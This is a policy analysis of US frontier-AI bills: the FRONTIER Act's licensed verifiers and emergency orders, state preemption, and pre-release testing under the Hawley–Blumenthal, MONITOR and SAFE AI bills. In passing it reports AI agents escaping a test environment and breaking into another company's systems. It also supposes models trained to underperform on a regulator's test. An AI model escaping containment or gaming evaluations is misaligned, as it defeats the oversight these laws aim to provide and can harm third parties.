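The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed verifier, which would have to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The bill calls these verifiers independent verification organisations (IVOs), as California's SB 813 does. Companies that signed the Accord, by contrast, can hire any outside auditor they like.

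### Three versions in six months

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first version on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It included rules for frontier models and also covered subjects including workforce development and international standards (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

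DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The Institute for Law & AI called it a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". The institute advised Congress not to pass the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

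The sponsors' next version was close to that description. On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which kept only the rules on frontier AI and narrowed the preemption. Trahan released a summary of a third version on November 19, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined the third version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

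| | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Three Republicans and three Democrats | The same six | Trahan, with no Republican |
| Who runs the system | The director of CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Private verifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on state law | Blocks laws on AI development for three years | Blocks rules on three frontier safety topics, with no end date | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

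The July bill also omits the June draft's whistleblower protection. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this protection the best-designed part of the June draft, because it covered the whole industry and employees could not sign their rights away. The July bill would let anyone confidentially report an incident to the government, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee who did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes a similar criticism.

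### Which companies the July bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three tiers for developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Placement in the higher tiers depends on a developer's revenue and spending over the previous three years, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
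|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessments |

The spending test would cover some well-funded start-ups that the state laws miss because their revenue is below $500 million. But a developer must meet both conditions, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

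The compliance audit for large developers is similar to the one in Illinois but with better access. The auditor could see the company's systems and speak to its staff, and the company would have to send the government an unredacted copy of anything it redacted for the public.

The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the three state laws do. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count even if nobody had been hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report either one, and even the smallest frontier developer could be fined for failing to report. The bill is weaker than California's law on misleading statements, because it prohibits only those that a company knowingly makes in its reports on new models.

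The government could use regulation to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. If better methods let companies build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

### The Under Secretary for AI Security

The July bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. The bill doesn't require Senate confirmation or give the official a fixed term, so the post would have little independence from the administration.

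In June the sponsors planned to give these duties to the director of CAISI, but the July bill does not mention CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes CAISI as sidelined and short of money and talent, and points to recent departures. Its author would still be surprised if a new office in the same department worked better.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing IVOs, and criteria for which changes to a model or framework are important enough to trigger new duties. The minimum requirements could fix the main weakness of the state laws, which let a company promise very little, because a framework would have to satisfy rules the company didn't write. Their effect would depend on the Under Secretary, who could demand particular tests or merely require a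 paragraph on each topic.

### Winning and losing a licence

An organisation that wanted to become an IVO would submit a plan setting out the benchmarks and methods it would use to assess developers, how it would keep these up to date, and how it would recommend fixes and check on them. It would also have to list its subcontractors and the qualifications of its staff.

The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

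The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if:

- the IVO's plan was materially misleading
- the IVO strayed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work
- it lost its independence from the industry
- its methods became obsolete
- it broke its other duties under the act
- models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

An IVO could escape the last of these by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, which the 2025 version of California's SB 813 mostly lacked. It may also encourage them to recommend dozens of fixes so that they are covered whatever goes wrong later.

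Revocation may be hard to use. If only three organisations had licences, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke one because doing so could leave a developer with no verifier able to take it on.

Very large developers would choose and pay their own IVO. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. It does not limit how long an IVO may keep the same client or how much of its income may come from one of these few developers.

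### What an assessment must conclude

The IVO must decide whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This is much harder than the auditor's task in Illinois, which is mainly to check compliance.

The bill defines safeguards as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. In the simplest case, with one possible benefit and one possible catastrophe, the condition is

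*p*(benefit) × *B* > *p*(catastrophe) × *C*,

where *B* is the value of the benefit and *C* is the cost of the catastrophe.

Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of producing $50 billion of benefits, an expected benefit of $45 billion. It also has a one-in-1,000 chance of enabling an attack that would cost $10 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion. The safeguards are acceptable because the expected benefit is larger. If the chance of the attack were one in 200, the expected loss would be $50 billion and the safeguards would be unacceptable. The verdict therefore depends on the difference between two small probabilities that nobody knows how to measure reliably.

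The test also lets developers skip cheap precautions. If the developer in this example could halve the risk of an attack by spending $100 million, it would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion. But the definition doesn't require this safeguard, because the model passes without it. The duty of reasonable care in California's vetoed SB 1047 would probably have required it. The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count. A developer could argue that its own profits do, even though the people harmed in an attack may never have used the model.

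The IVO would report at least every six months, and the bill sets a timetable for what follows:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing how it has responded or will respond to the recommended fixes.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that response is adequate.
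4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to submit a supplementary report. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. The assessments also cover models that a company uses only internally. Both the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General can read the unredacted reports, whereas SB 315 gives Illinois officials no right to do so.

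The bill does not clearly require developers to fix the problems that verifiers find. A developer must describe its response to the recommendations, and it can be fined for failing to send that description or for misrepresenting its response. The bill does not penalise a developer simply for having inadequate safeguards. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might create the missing duty. Without such rules, a developer could receive two damning reports a year, publish the redacted versions and carry on, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

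The assessments would also be slow to start, because the duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If the bill had become law on January 1, 2027 and the first licence had followed that autumn, very large developers would have had until autumn 2028 to hire an IVO. An Under Secretary who disliked the system could delay the duty indefinitely by not licensing any IVOs.

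### Fines, immunity and a yearly report

A developer that broke the July bill's main rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. That makes the penalties much larger than those in the state laws. A developer that refused its IVO access to a model for 100 days could owe $100 million. But in the earlier example, where a developer gains $50 million from a violation and has a 10 percent chance of being caught, the maximum fine would be enough to deter it only if the violation lasted 500 days.

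The US Attorney General could sue for these fines or ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general who opted in could sue too, but if the US Attorney General brought a case over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. An administration friendly to a developer could use this to take over a strong state case and settle it for little.

IVOs would have broad immunity from lawsuits. If a model an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, since one catastrophe could produce claims far larger than any verifier's assets. But this immunity would also cover gross carelessness, leaving the threat of losing their licence as the main check on verifiers. Developers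 would get no immunity, unlike in the first version of California's SB 813.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, would report to lawmakers on the verifiers every year. It would have to count the licensed IVOs, assess whether they could meet demand, identify barriers to new entrants, and evaluate the IVOs' independence from the AI industry. New York City's experience with its hiring law suggests that regular review is a useful precaution. However, the agency would only make recommendations, which the Under Secretary could ignore.

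### Emergency orders

The July bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the model's development and internal use as well as its release. It would normally extend to modified copies and to later models trained largely on the original model's outputs.

Suppose an IVO concludes that a developer's model can plan and carry out attacks on power grids and that its safeguards don't work. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issues the order, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent.

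The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. If it asks on March 15, the Secretary must decide by April 14. The provisional order expires by April 19, so the Secretary must issue a final order, with written findings, to keep the model offline after that. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires new findings based on the facts at that time.

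A company that breaks an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so a company of that size could afford the fine. The criminal penalty for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison, would worry its executives more.

A Secretary could also misuse these powers. A court could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, and a large developer could lose billions of dollars in 45 days without its best model. The bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" chance of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. A Secretary could therefore argue that the risk need only exist now, even if the harm might be years away. On that reading, many frontier models might count as imminent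 risks.

The bill does limit political pressure in another way. Emergency orders would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not avoid giving reasons by blocking a launch with private warnings. They could still act against a company on other grounds, as the Defense Department did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

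OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in the week the bill appeared, and several sponsors had that escape in mind. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A month later another sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

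### Who should set the standard?

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that Congress can't write fixed safety tests into law because good ones don't exist yet. A test that is demanding this year may be trivial for next year's models. Several IVOs could try different methods, drop the ones that fail and replace the rest as models improve, whereas an agency would need a formal rulemaking to change a test. The July bill requires each IVO to plan for updating its methods and makes obsolete methods a reason to revoke its licence. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes the auditing of frontier AI, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements (Capitol Releases).

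In a letter of September 16, 2026, a coalition took the opposite position, that the government must set binding standards itself. This is a good point, and it applies to verifiers as much as to the EU's standards committees. Specialists may well work out faster than officials how to measure a model's knowledge of biological weapons, but a private firm that the developer pays has no special claim to decide how much risk of an epidemic the public should accept.

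The July bill doesn't completely avoid that question, because the Under Secretary must find every element of an IVO's plan adequate before licensing the IVO. Approving a plan that allows a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe in effect sets a standard. But the Under Secretary would be setting standards one licence at a time, and could approve a second IVO's plan that allowed only a one-in-100,000 chance. Developers would then have a reason to choose the IVO with the looser limit. A regulation would apply the same limit to everyone, and the public could comment on it beforehand.

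The government could set binding limits before good tests exist. It could decide what a model must not do, such as give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and license verifiers to work out how to test for it. Hadfield and Clark's original proposal divided the work in much this way. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary could move in that direction by writing strict minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, but would not have to.

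Trahan's November revision keeps the IVOs and the government's power to block dangerous models, but it doesn't settle the dispute in the coalition's favour. Hashim and colleagues say it sets no binding federal safety standards and is less prescriptive than the other two main frontier AI bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.

### One national rule or fifty

The biggest change in November was to preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The June draft's three-year block on state laws reached well beyond catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said the block would have overridden a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data, the Washington Examiner reported.

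The July bill was narrower but had no expiry date. It would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws this ban was aimed at, which suggests that the word "new" did not spare existing laws. States could have kept their general laws, such as those California invoked in its suit against OpenAI, and their rules on child protection, AI use and state procurement.

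Narrowing the clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the preemption clause in the June draft, backed the July bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan.

The July clause would have barred states from requiring developers to disclose their safety tests or hire auditors. But its wording didn't clearly bar states from taking the stronger measure of prohibiting the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as New York's legislature tried to do in 2025.

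California could also have lost the power to enforce its framework rules months before any federal ones replaced them. The clause would apparently have taken effect as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have had up to a year to publish a federal safety framework and hire a compliance auditor.

The case for a single national rule is partly about cost. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the sponsors, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork" (Rep. Jay Obernolte). The three state laws are so similar that this overstates the present problem, but it could become accurate if a dozen states each accredited their own verifiers. A developer might then need a dozen overlapping assessments, and every extra team with access to its systems would give thieves another route to its models. The federal government also has intelligence about foreign hackers that no state can match, and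 its orders apply across the country.

One argument for allowing stronger state laws is that three states have enacted frontier safety laws, while Congress has enacted none. States are also a backup when federal officials don't enforce the rules. The Commerce Secretary and the Under Secretary would both answer to the president, but California's attorney general doesn't. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the federal law might not survive review, and calls displacing state laws in the meantime "a bold bet."

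A federal minimum that states can exceed has most of the benefits of both federal and state regulation. Every developer would face the same basic duties, and a state that learned from an accident could add to them without waiting for Congress. The November version takes this approach, leaving stronger state laws in force. Companies would have less certainty, since they would have to comply with the federal law and any stricter state laws. For now that seems a reasonable tradeoff, because nobody yet knows whether licensed verifiers will do a good job, and a state could require something else if they don't.

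### The new Congress

H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). Subramanyam had hoped a committee would debate and amend it in September. On September 16, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan push for faster action (Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)).

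The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Trahan could introduce the same text the next day, but it would get a new number and start again in committee. The same is true of every other pending AI bill.

Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help Trahan, who sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, but that won't be enough to make her bill law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump, who still opposes federal AI legislation, could veto anything that passed. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

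Trahan will therefore still need Republican votes, and an obvious thing for Republicans to ask for in return is preemption, which Obernolte has long wanted. By then the New York and Illinois laws, which take effect on January 1, will be in force, so a deal that restored the July clause would remove duties that developers had already begun to carry out.

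## Federal approval before release: three bills

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let developers release a model without prior approval, and the Commerce Secretary could stop it only in an emergency. Three other bills would involve the federal government before a model's release. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their most powerful systems to government testing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a release. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model.

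Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed creating an agency to license the most capable AI at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley and Blumenthal, who led that hearing, proposed a licensing system a few months later. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration then dropped its predecessor's focus on AI risks and concentrated on winning a race with China, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

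Trump's June order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the voluntary review and other federal measures together amount to "a de facto licensing regime". If the think tank is right, a statute would mainly add written criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

Senators Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the department whatever it needs, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. The bill would bar developers that haven't complied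 from selling the system, publishing it or giving outsiders access to it.

The department would run classified tests, including attempts by skilled attackers to get around a model's safeguards. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks it found and possible safety measures.

The bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that took part and supplied everything the department asked for could release its model the day after receiving a terrible report. But the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and doesn't define what taking part means, so an Energy Secretary who disliked a model could keep asking for more material and argue that the developer hadn't yet complied. Chinese officials turned a filing requirement into an approval requirement in a similar way, though an American developer could challenge the tactic in court.

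The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation, and the bill sets no maximum. The minimum would be about half a percent of Anthropic's recent daily revenue. A large developer could treat that as a cost of doing business unless a court imposed much more.

The sponsors' larger aim is to find out what a permanent system should look like. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan, based on the test results, with proposals for standards, certification and licensing. The plan would also have to cover how to monitor AI hardware and whether the country needs a new agency. The Secretary would update it every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, testing would have to begin by April and the plan would be due in late December.

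The programme must also develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if it seems likely to arise. The options can include nationalisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, welcomes this in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a sign that the senators take the danger seriously.

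MIRI's main criticism is that the bill requires no disclosure before a company starts training a model or using it internally. The gap may be smaller than MIRI suggests. The bill covers developers that have taken steps to start a training run, and they must supply material on request whether or not they plan a release. The Energy Department could therefore ask about a model still in training, but it couldn't stop the company from using the model internally.

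### The MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. The bill would require developers to get approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this "a full-on licensing regime".

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (September 2026) praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and wanted the law to require them. His bill, like the FRONTIER Act, relies on IVOs to evaluate models. A bad report would matter more under Schiff's bill because the regulator could refuse approval. Developers would also gain more from finding a lenient verifier, so the rules on who chooses and pays the verifier would need to be stricter than in a system that ends with a published report.

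Early accounts of the bill don't describe its test for approval, its time limits or its appeals process. General administrative law would fill part of the gap. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a company can ask a federal court to overturn a final decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence, or to order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay. Neither remedy is quick, so a developer could win its case a year later, after its competitors had released something better.

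A fixed deadline would help, but Congress would also have to decide what happens when the regulator misses it. Automatic approval protects companies from a slow agency, but it could let through the most complicated and dangerous models because they take longest to evaluate. Automatic refusal would stop those models, but it could also keep safe ones off the market just because the agency was slow. As a compromise, Congress could let the regulator extend the deadline once, with written reasons that a court could review.

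Federal approval would also give an administration a lot of power over individual companies. The regulator would sit in a department whose head answers to the president, and an official could delay a model because the administration disliked the company that made it. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons would make that harder to hide.

### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. They have not introduced the bill. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process", with civil penalties for violations. They also promise safety frameworks and incident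 reporting, which the states already require.

Under the draft, government staff working inside the companies would test a model before the company's own employees used it, and again before release. The model would have to meet safety standards the government set through CAISI. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous and could issue emergency orders to halt a model.

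Other industries have resident inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every US nuclear power plant, and a slaughterhouse can't sell its meat across state lines without federal inspection. An evaluator who works alongside developers could notice a problem weeks before it appeared in a formal report, and could ask the engineer who understands it. Testing inside the company also avoids sending a copy of the weights to a government laboratory that thieves could target. The advantage of the S. 2938 approach is that the department controls the equipment and can test a model without the developer watching. Evaluators inside a company would need their own secure computers to do the same.

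The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If Hugging Face suffered losses when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, such a rule could let it recover them without proving that OpenAI was careless. It's less clear who would pay if a criminal tricked a model into attacking a hospital, because the criminal intended the attack even though the developer didn't.

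The most unusual part of the draft concerns the speed of AI progress. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources it puts into development. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people directing the work.

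Limits on resources would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. If CAISI let a developer use at most twice as much computing power for each new model as for the last one, inspectors could check compliance against the developer's data centre records. But if the developer found a training method that was four times as efficient, the new model could improve as much as if computing power had grown eightfold. A limit on capabilities would address this more directly, but a developer can't be sure what a model can do until after training it. By then the model may already exceed the limit, and CAISI would have to decide whether the company could keep it.

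The draft's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but its big weakness is that most of the other measures would take 18 months to apply. If the draft had become law in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a breakthrough in its Mythos model's cybersecurity abilities, most of its rules would not have applied until October 2027.

### One hacking model under each bill

Suppose a developer trains a model that can break into well-defended company networks without human help. Its safeguards block most requests for an attack, but an expert can get around them. The developer wants its own researchers to use the model now and plans to sell it in three months.

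| Decision | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model before release? | The Energy Department | A private verifier | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who decides whether staff may use it? | The developer | The developer, since approval applies to release | The developer, once evaluators have tested it against government standards |
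| Who decides whether it goes on sale? | The developer, if it has taken part in the programme | The Commerce Department's new regulator | The developer, unless the model fails the standards or the Commerce Secretary blocks it |

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the department's testers would probably get past the model's safeguards and recommend stronger ones, but the developer could start selling the model unchanged. The test would still be useful because national security agencies could prepare for such attacks and Congress would have evidence for a stricter law.

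Under the MONITOR Act, the verifier would report the same flaw to the regulator, who could refuse approval until the developer fixed it. This would give the developer a strong reason to fix it quickly, but its researchers could be using the model in the meantime, perhaps with internet access.

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would find the flaw before the researchers started work. They could also ask whether the company's own computers can contain the model, a question the other two bills leave to the developer. If the developer tried to sell the model without fixing the safeguards, the Commerce Secretary could intervene. If the model later attacked someone without being instructed to, the victim could sue.

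A regulator can approve a model for limited use instead of refusing it or allowing everyone to use it. It could let vetted security firms use this one to find and repair weaknesses in software, and reconsider general release a few months later.

### Lessons from drug approval

Advocates of licensing often point to medicines. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues that the United States vets "cars, medicines, and nuclear technology" before they reach the public and should do the same for its most powerful AI models. Medicines are a much better example than cars, because US car manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

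In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. A company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept it off the market by repeatedly telling the company that its evidence was incomplete. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies must wait for the FDA's approval and show that their drugs work.

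The MONITOR Act resembles the 1962 system, and a power to block a release resembles the 1938 system. The difference matters most when the regulator is overworked. If developers finished 15 models a year and officials had time to evaluate only 10, the other five would be released unexamined under a bare power to block but would have to wait under a licensing rule. The SAFE AI Act falls between the two, because its evaluators must test every covered model but the Secretary has to act to stop one that meets the standards.

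Drug law also controls what happens before approval. A company must tell the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial. Trials normally start with a small group and expand only if the results are good. The SAFE AI Act's check before internal use comes closest to this.

Testing before release can prove less about an AI model's safety than a clinical trial can about a drug's. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. Unlike patients in a trial, attackers try to cause failures, and they share what works. If one prompt in ten million defeats a model's safeguards, a test with 100,000 random prompts has only a 1 percent chance of finding one. Thousands of determined users may find one in a week, and then everyone can use it. Skilled testers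 search much better than chance, but regulators have no simple way to calculate how much the testers have missed.

A drug is also a fixed substance that the FDA approves for stated uses. A general-purpose model has too many uses to list, and its developer may change it every few weeks. Requiring approval for every update would delay security fixes. But if no updates needed approval, a developer could get a cautious version approved and then weaken its safeguards. A licensing law therefore needs a rule on which changes are big enough to require a new application, like the one the FRONTIER Act has for its verifiers.

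Most of a drug's risk falls on the people who take it and get the benefit, while a hacking model's victims may never have heard of it, which is a reason to control such models more strictly than drugs. But national approval protects less against AI than against drugs, because criminals can use a foreign model against an American hospital, whereas a drug approved only abroad does little harm to Americans who don't take it. MIRI therefore wants the Energy Department's permanent plan to deal with AI development abroad, most likely through international agreements.

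### Delay

Trials of a new drug take years, and the FDA then aims to decide on a standard application about ten months after accepting it for review. Many AI models would be out of date before a process that long finished.

The costs can be large even with a quicker review. Suppose a model would bring in $10 million a day and the government takes 60 days to approve it. The developer loses up to $600 million, and its customers lose whatever they would have gained from using the model. If the review could prevent an attack causing $100 billion of damage, it would have to cut the chance of that attack by 0.6 percentage points to justify a $600 million loss. A reduction that large is plausible for a model that can break into company networks, but not for most models, so the rules should cover only the few that might be this dangerous.

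Officials also have a bias towards caution. If they approve something that kills people, the victims are easier to identify than the people who suffer because a useful product came late. The number of new drugs reaching the US market each year fell by more than half after 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman blamed the new law, though others noted that the decline had begun before it.

Supporters can reply that developers already spend time testing models before release, and that much of the government's work could happen in parallel. The best argument for placing evaluators inside companies is that they could start while the model was still in training and finish soon after the company's own tests. Pre-release rules would also apply to every covered developer in the country, so a careful company would have less to fear from a domestic rival that skips testing, but the rules wouldn't slow down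 foreign competitors. New firms would suffer most from a long review because they have less money to cover their expenses while they wait.

### Who would do the work?

Third Way supports mandatory review but says that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models systematically. The FDA, which also regulates food and medical devices, spends more than that in a day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another federal proposal, reaches a similar conclusion about capacity. CAISI's capacity to review models limits how strict a requirement for review before release can be in practice.

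More money would help. The June draft of the House bill would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, even though that draft gave no agency a veto. Money could also come from fees, as it does at the FDA, where drug companies pay more than $4 million for a typical new application and the money funds reviewers. A $5 million fee on each of 20 frontier models a year would raise the same $100 million as the House draft.

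AI companies can pay experts far more than a government department can, so money alone won't solve the problem. The three bills handle this differently. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, whose national laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest computers. That expertise would be valuable for testing AI models' knowledge of weapons, but less so for testing their ability to hack. Schiff's bill relies on private verifiers, which can pay higher salaries but depend on the industry for business. The SAFE AI Act would require the most from the government, which would need enough evaluators to work in every covered company.

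The SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait is a long time to go without rules, but CAISI would have to hire and train most of its evaluators and write the standards in that period. The Institute for Security and Technology expects building the tests and a pool of certified assessors to take several years. Phasing the rules in would be better. Evaluators could start with hacking, where a test can show directly whether a model broke into a network, and add other dangers as they learned how to measure them.

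### Deciding what is safe enough

A regulator that can refuse to approve a model needs grounds for doing so. Drug reviewers ask whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular group of patients. There is no agreed equivalent test for AI, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that measures of loss of control and self-improvement don't exist yet.

One option is to compare a new model with those already on the market and approve it if it adds little danger. This is practical, but small increases add up. Suppose existing models help a novice attacker succeed 20 percent of the time, and the regulator approves any model that raises that rate by no more than a twentieth of its current level. After ten approvals, the rate could reach 33 percent, although no single decision looked reckless.

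A fixed limit avoids this. For example, CAISI could give expert attackers two weeks to defeat a model's safeguards, then refuse general release if the model breaks into a standard test network in more than 1% of attempts. Developers would know what to aim for, though the number would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are. CAISI would have to update the network regularly and keep it secret, or companies could train their models to do badly on that one test.

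Hawley and Blumenthal would instead gather evidence first and write the standard later. That was sensible in 2025, and it spares companies from arbitrary refusals. But it leaves the government without the power to stop a model that obviously fails every test. Congress could require the testing now and let the Energy Secretary block only the clearest failures until the permanent plan is ready.

The lack of a test is most dangerous in a law that also overrides state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could quickly override state laws and then wait years for the federal tests meant to replace them. Schiff's bill and the SAFE AI Act avoid this by leaving stronger state laws in place.

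### Free speech

US courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get permission before publishing something. Developers could argue that a model's weights or answers are speech, which would make licensing unconstitutional in some cases.

Courts have both accepted and rejected free-speech arguments about software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who had challenged a requirement to get a government licence before publishing encryption code. The panel treated the code as speech, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In 2001 another appeals court also accepted that code is speech, but upheld a judge's ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot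 company Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

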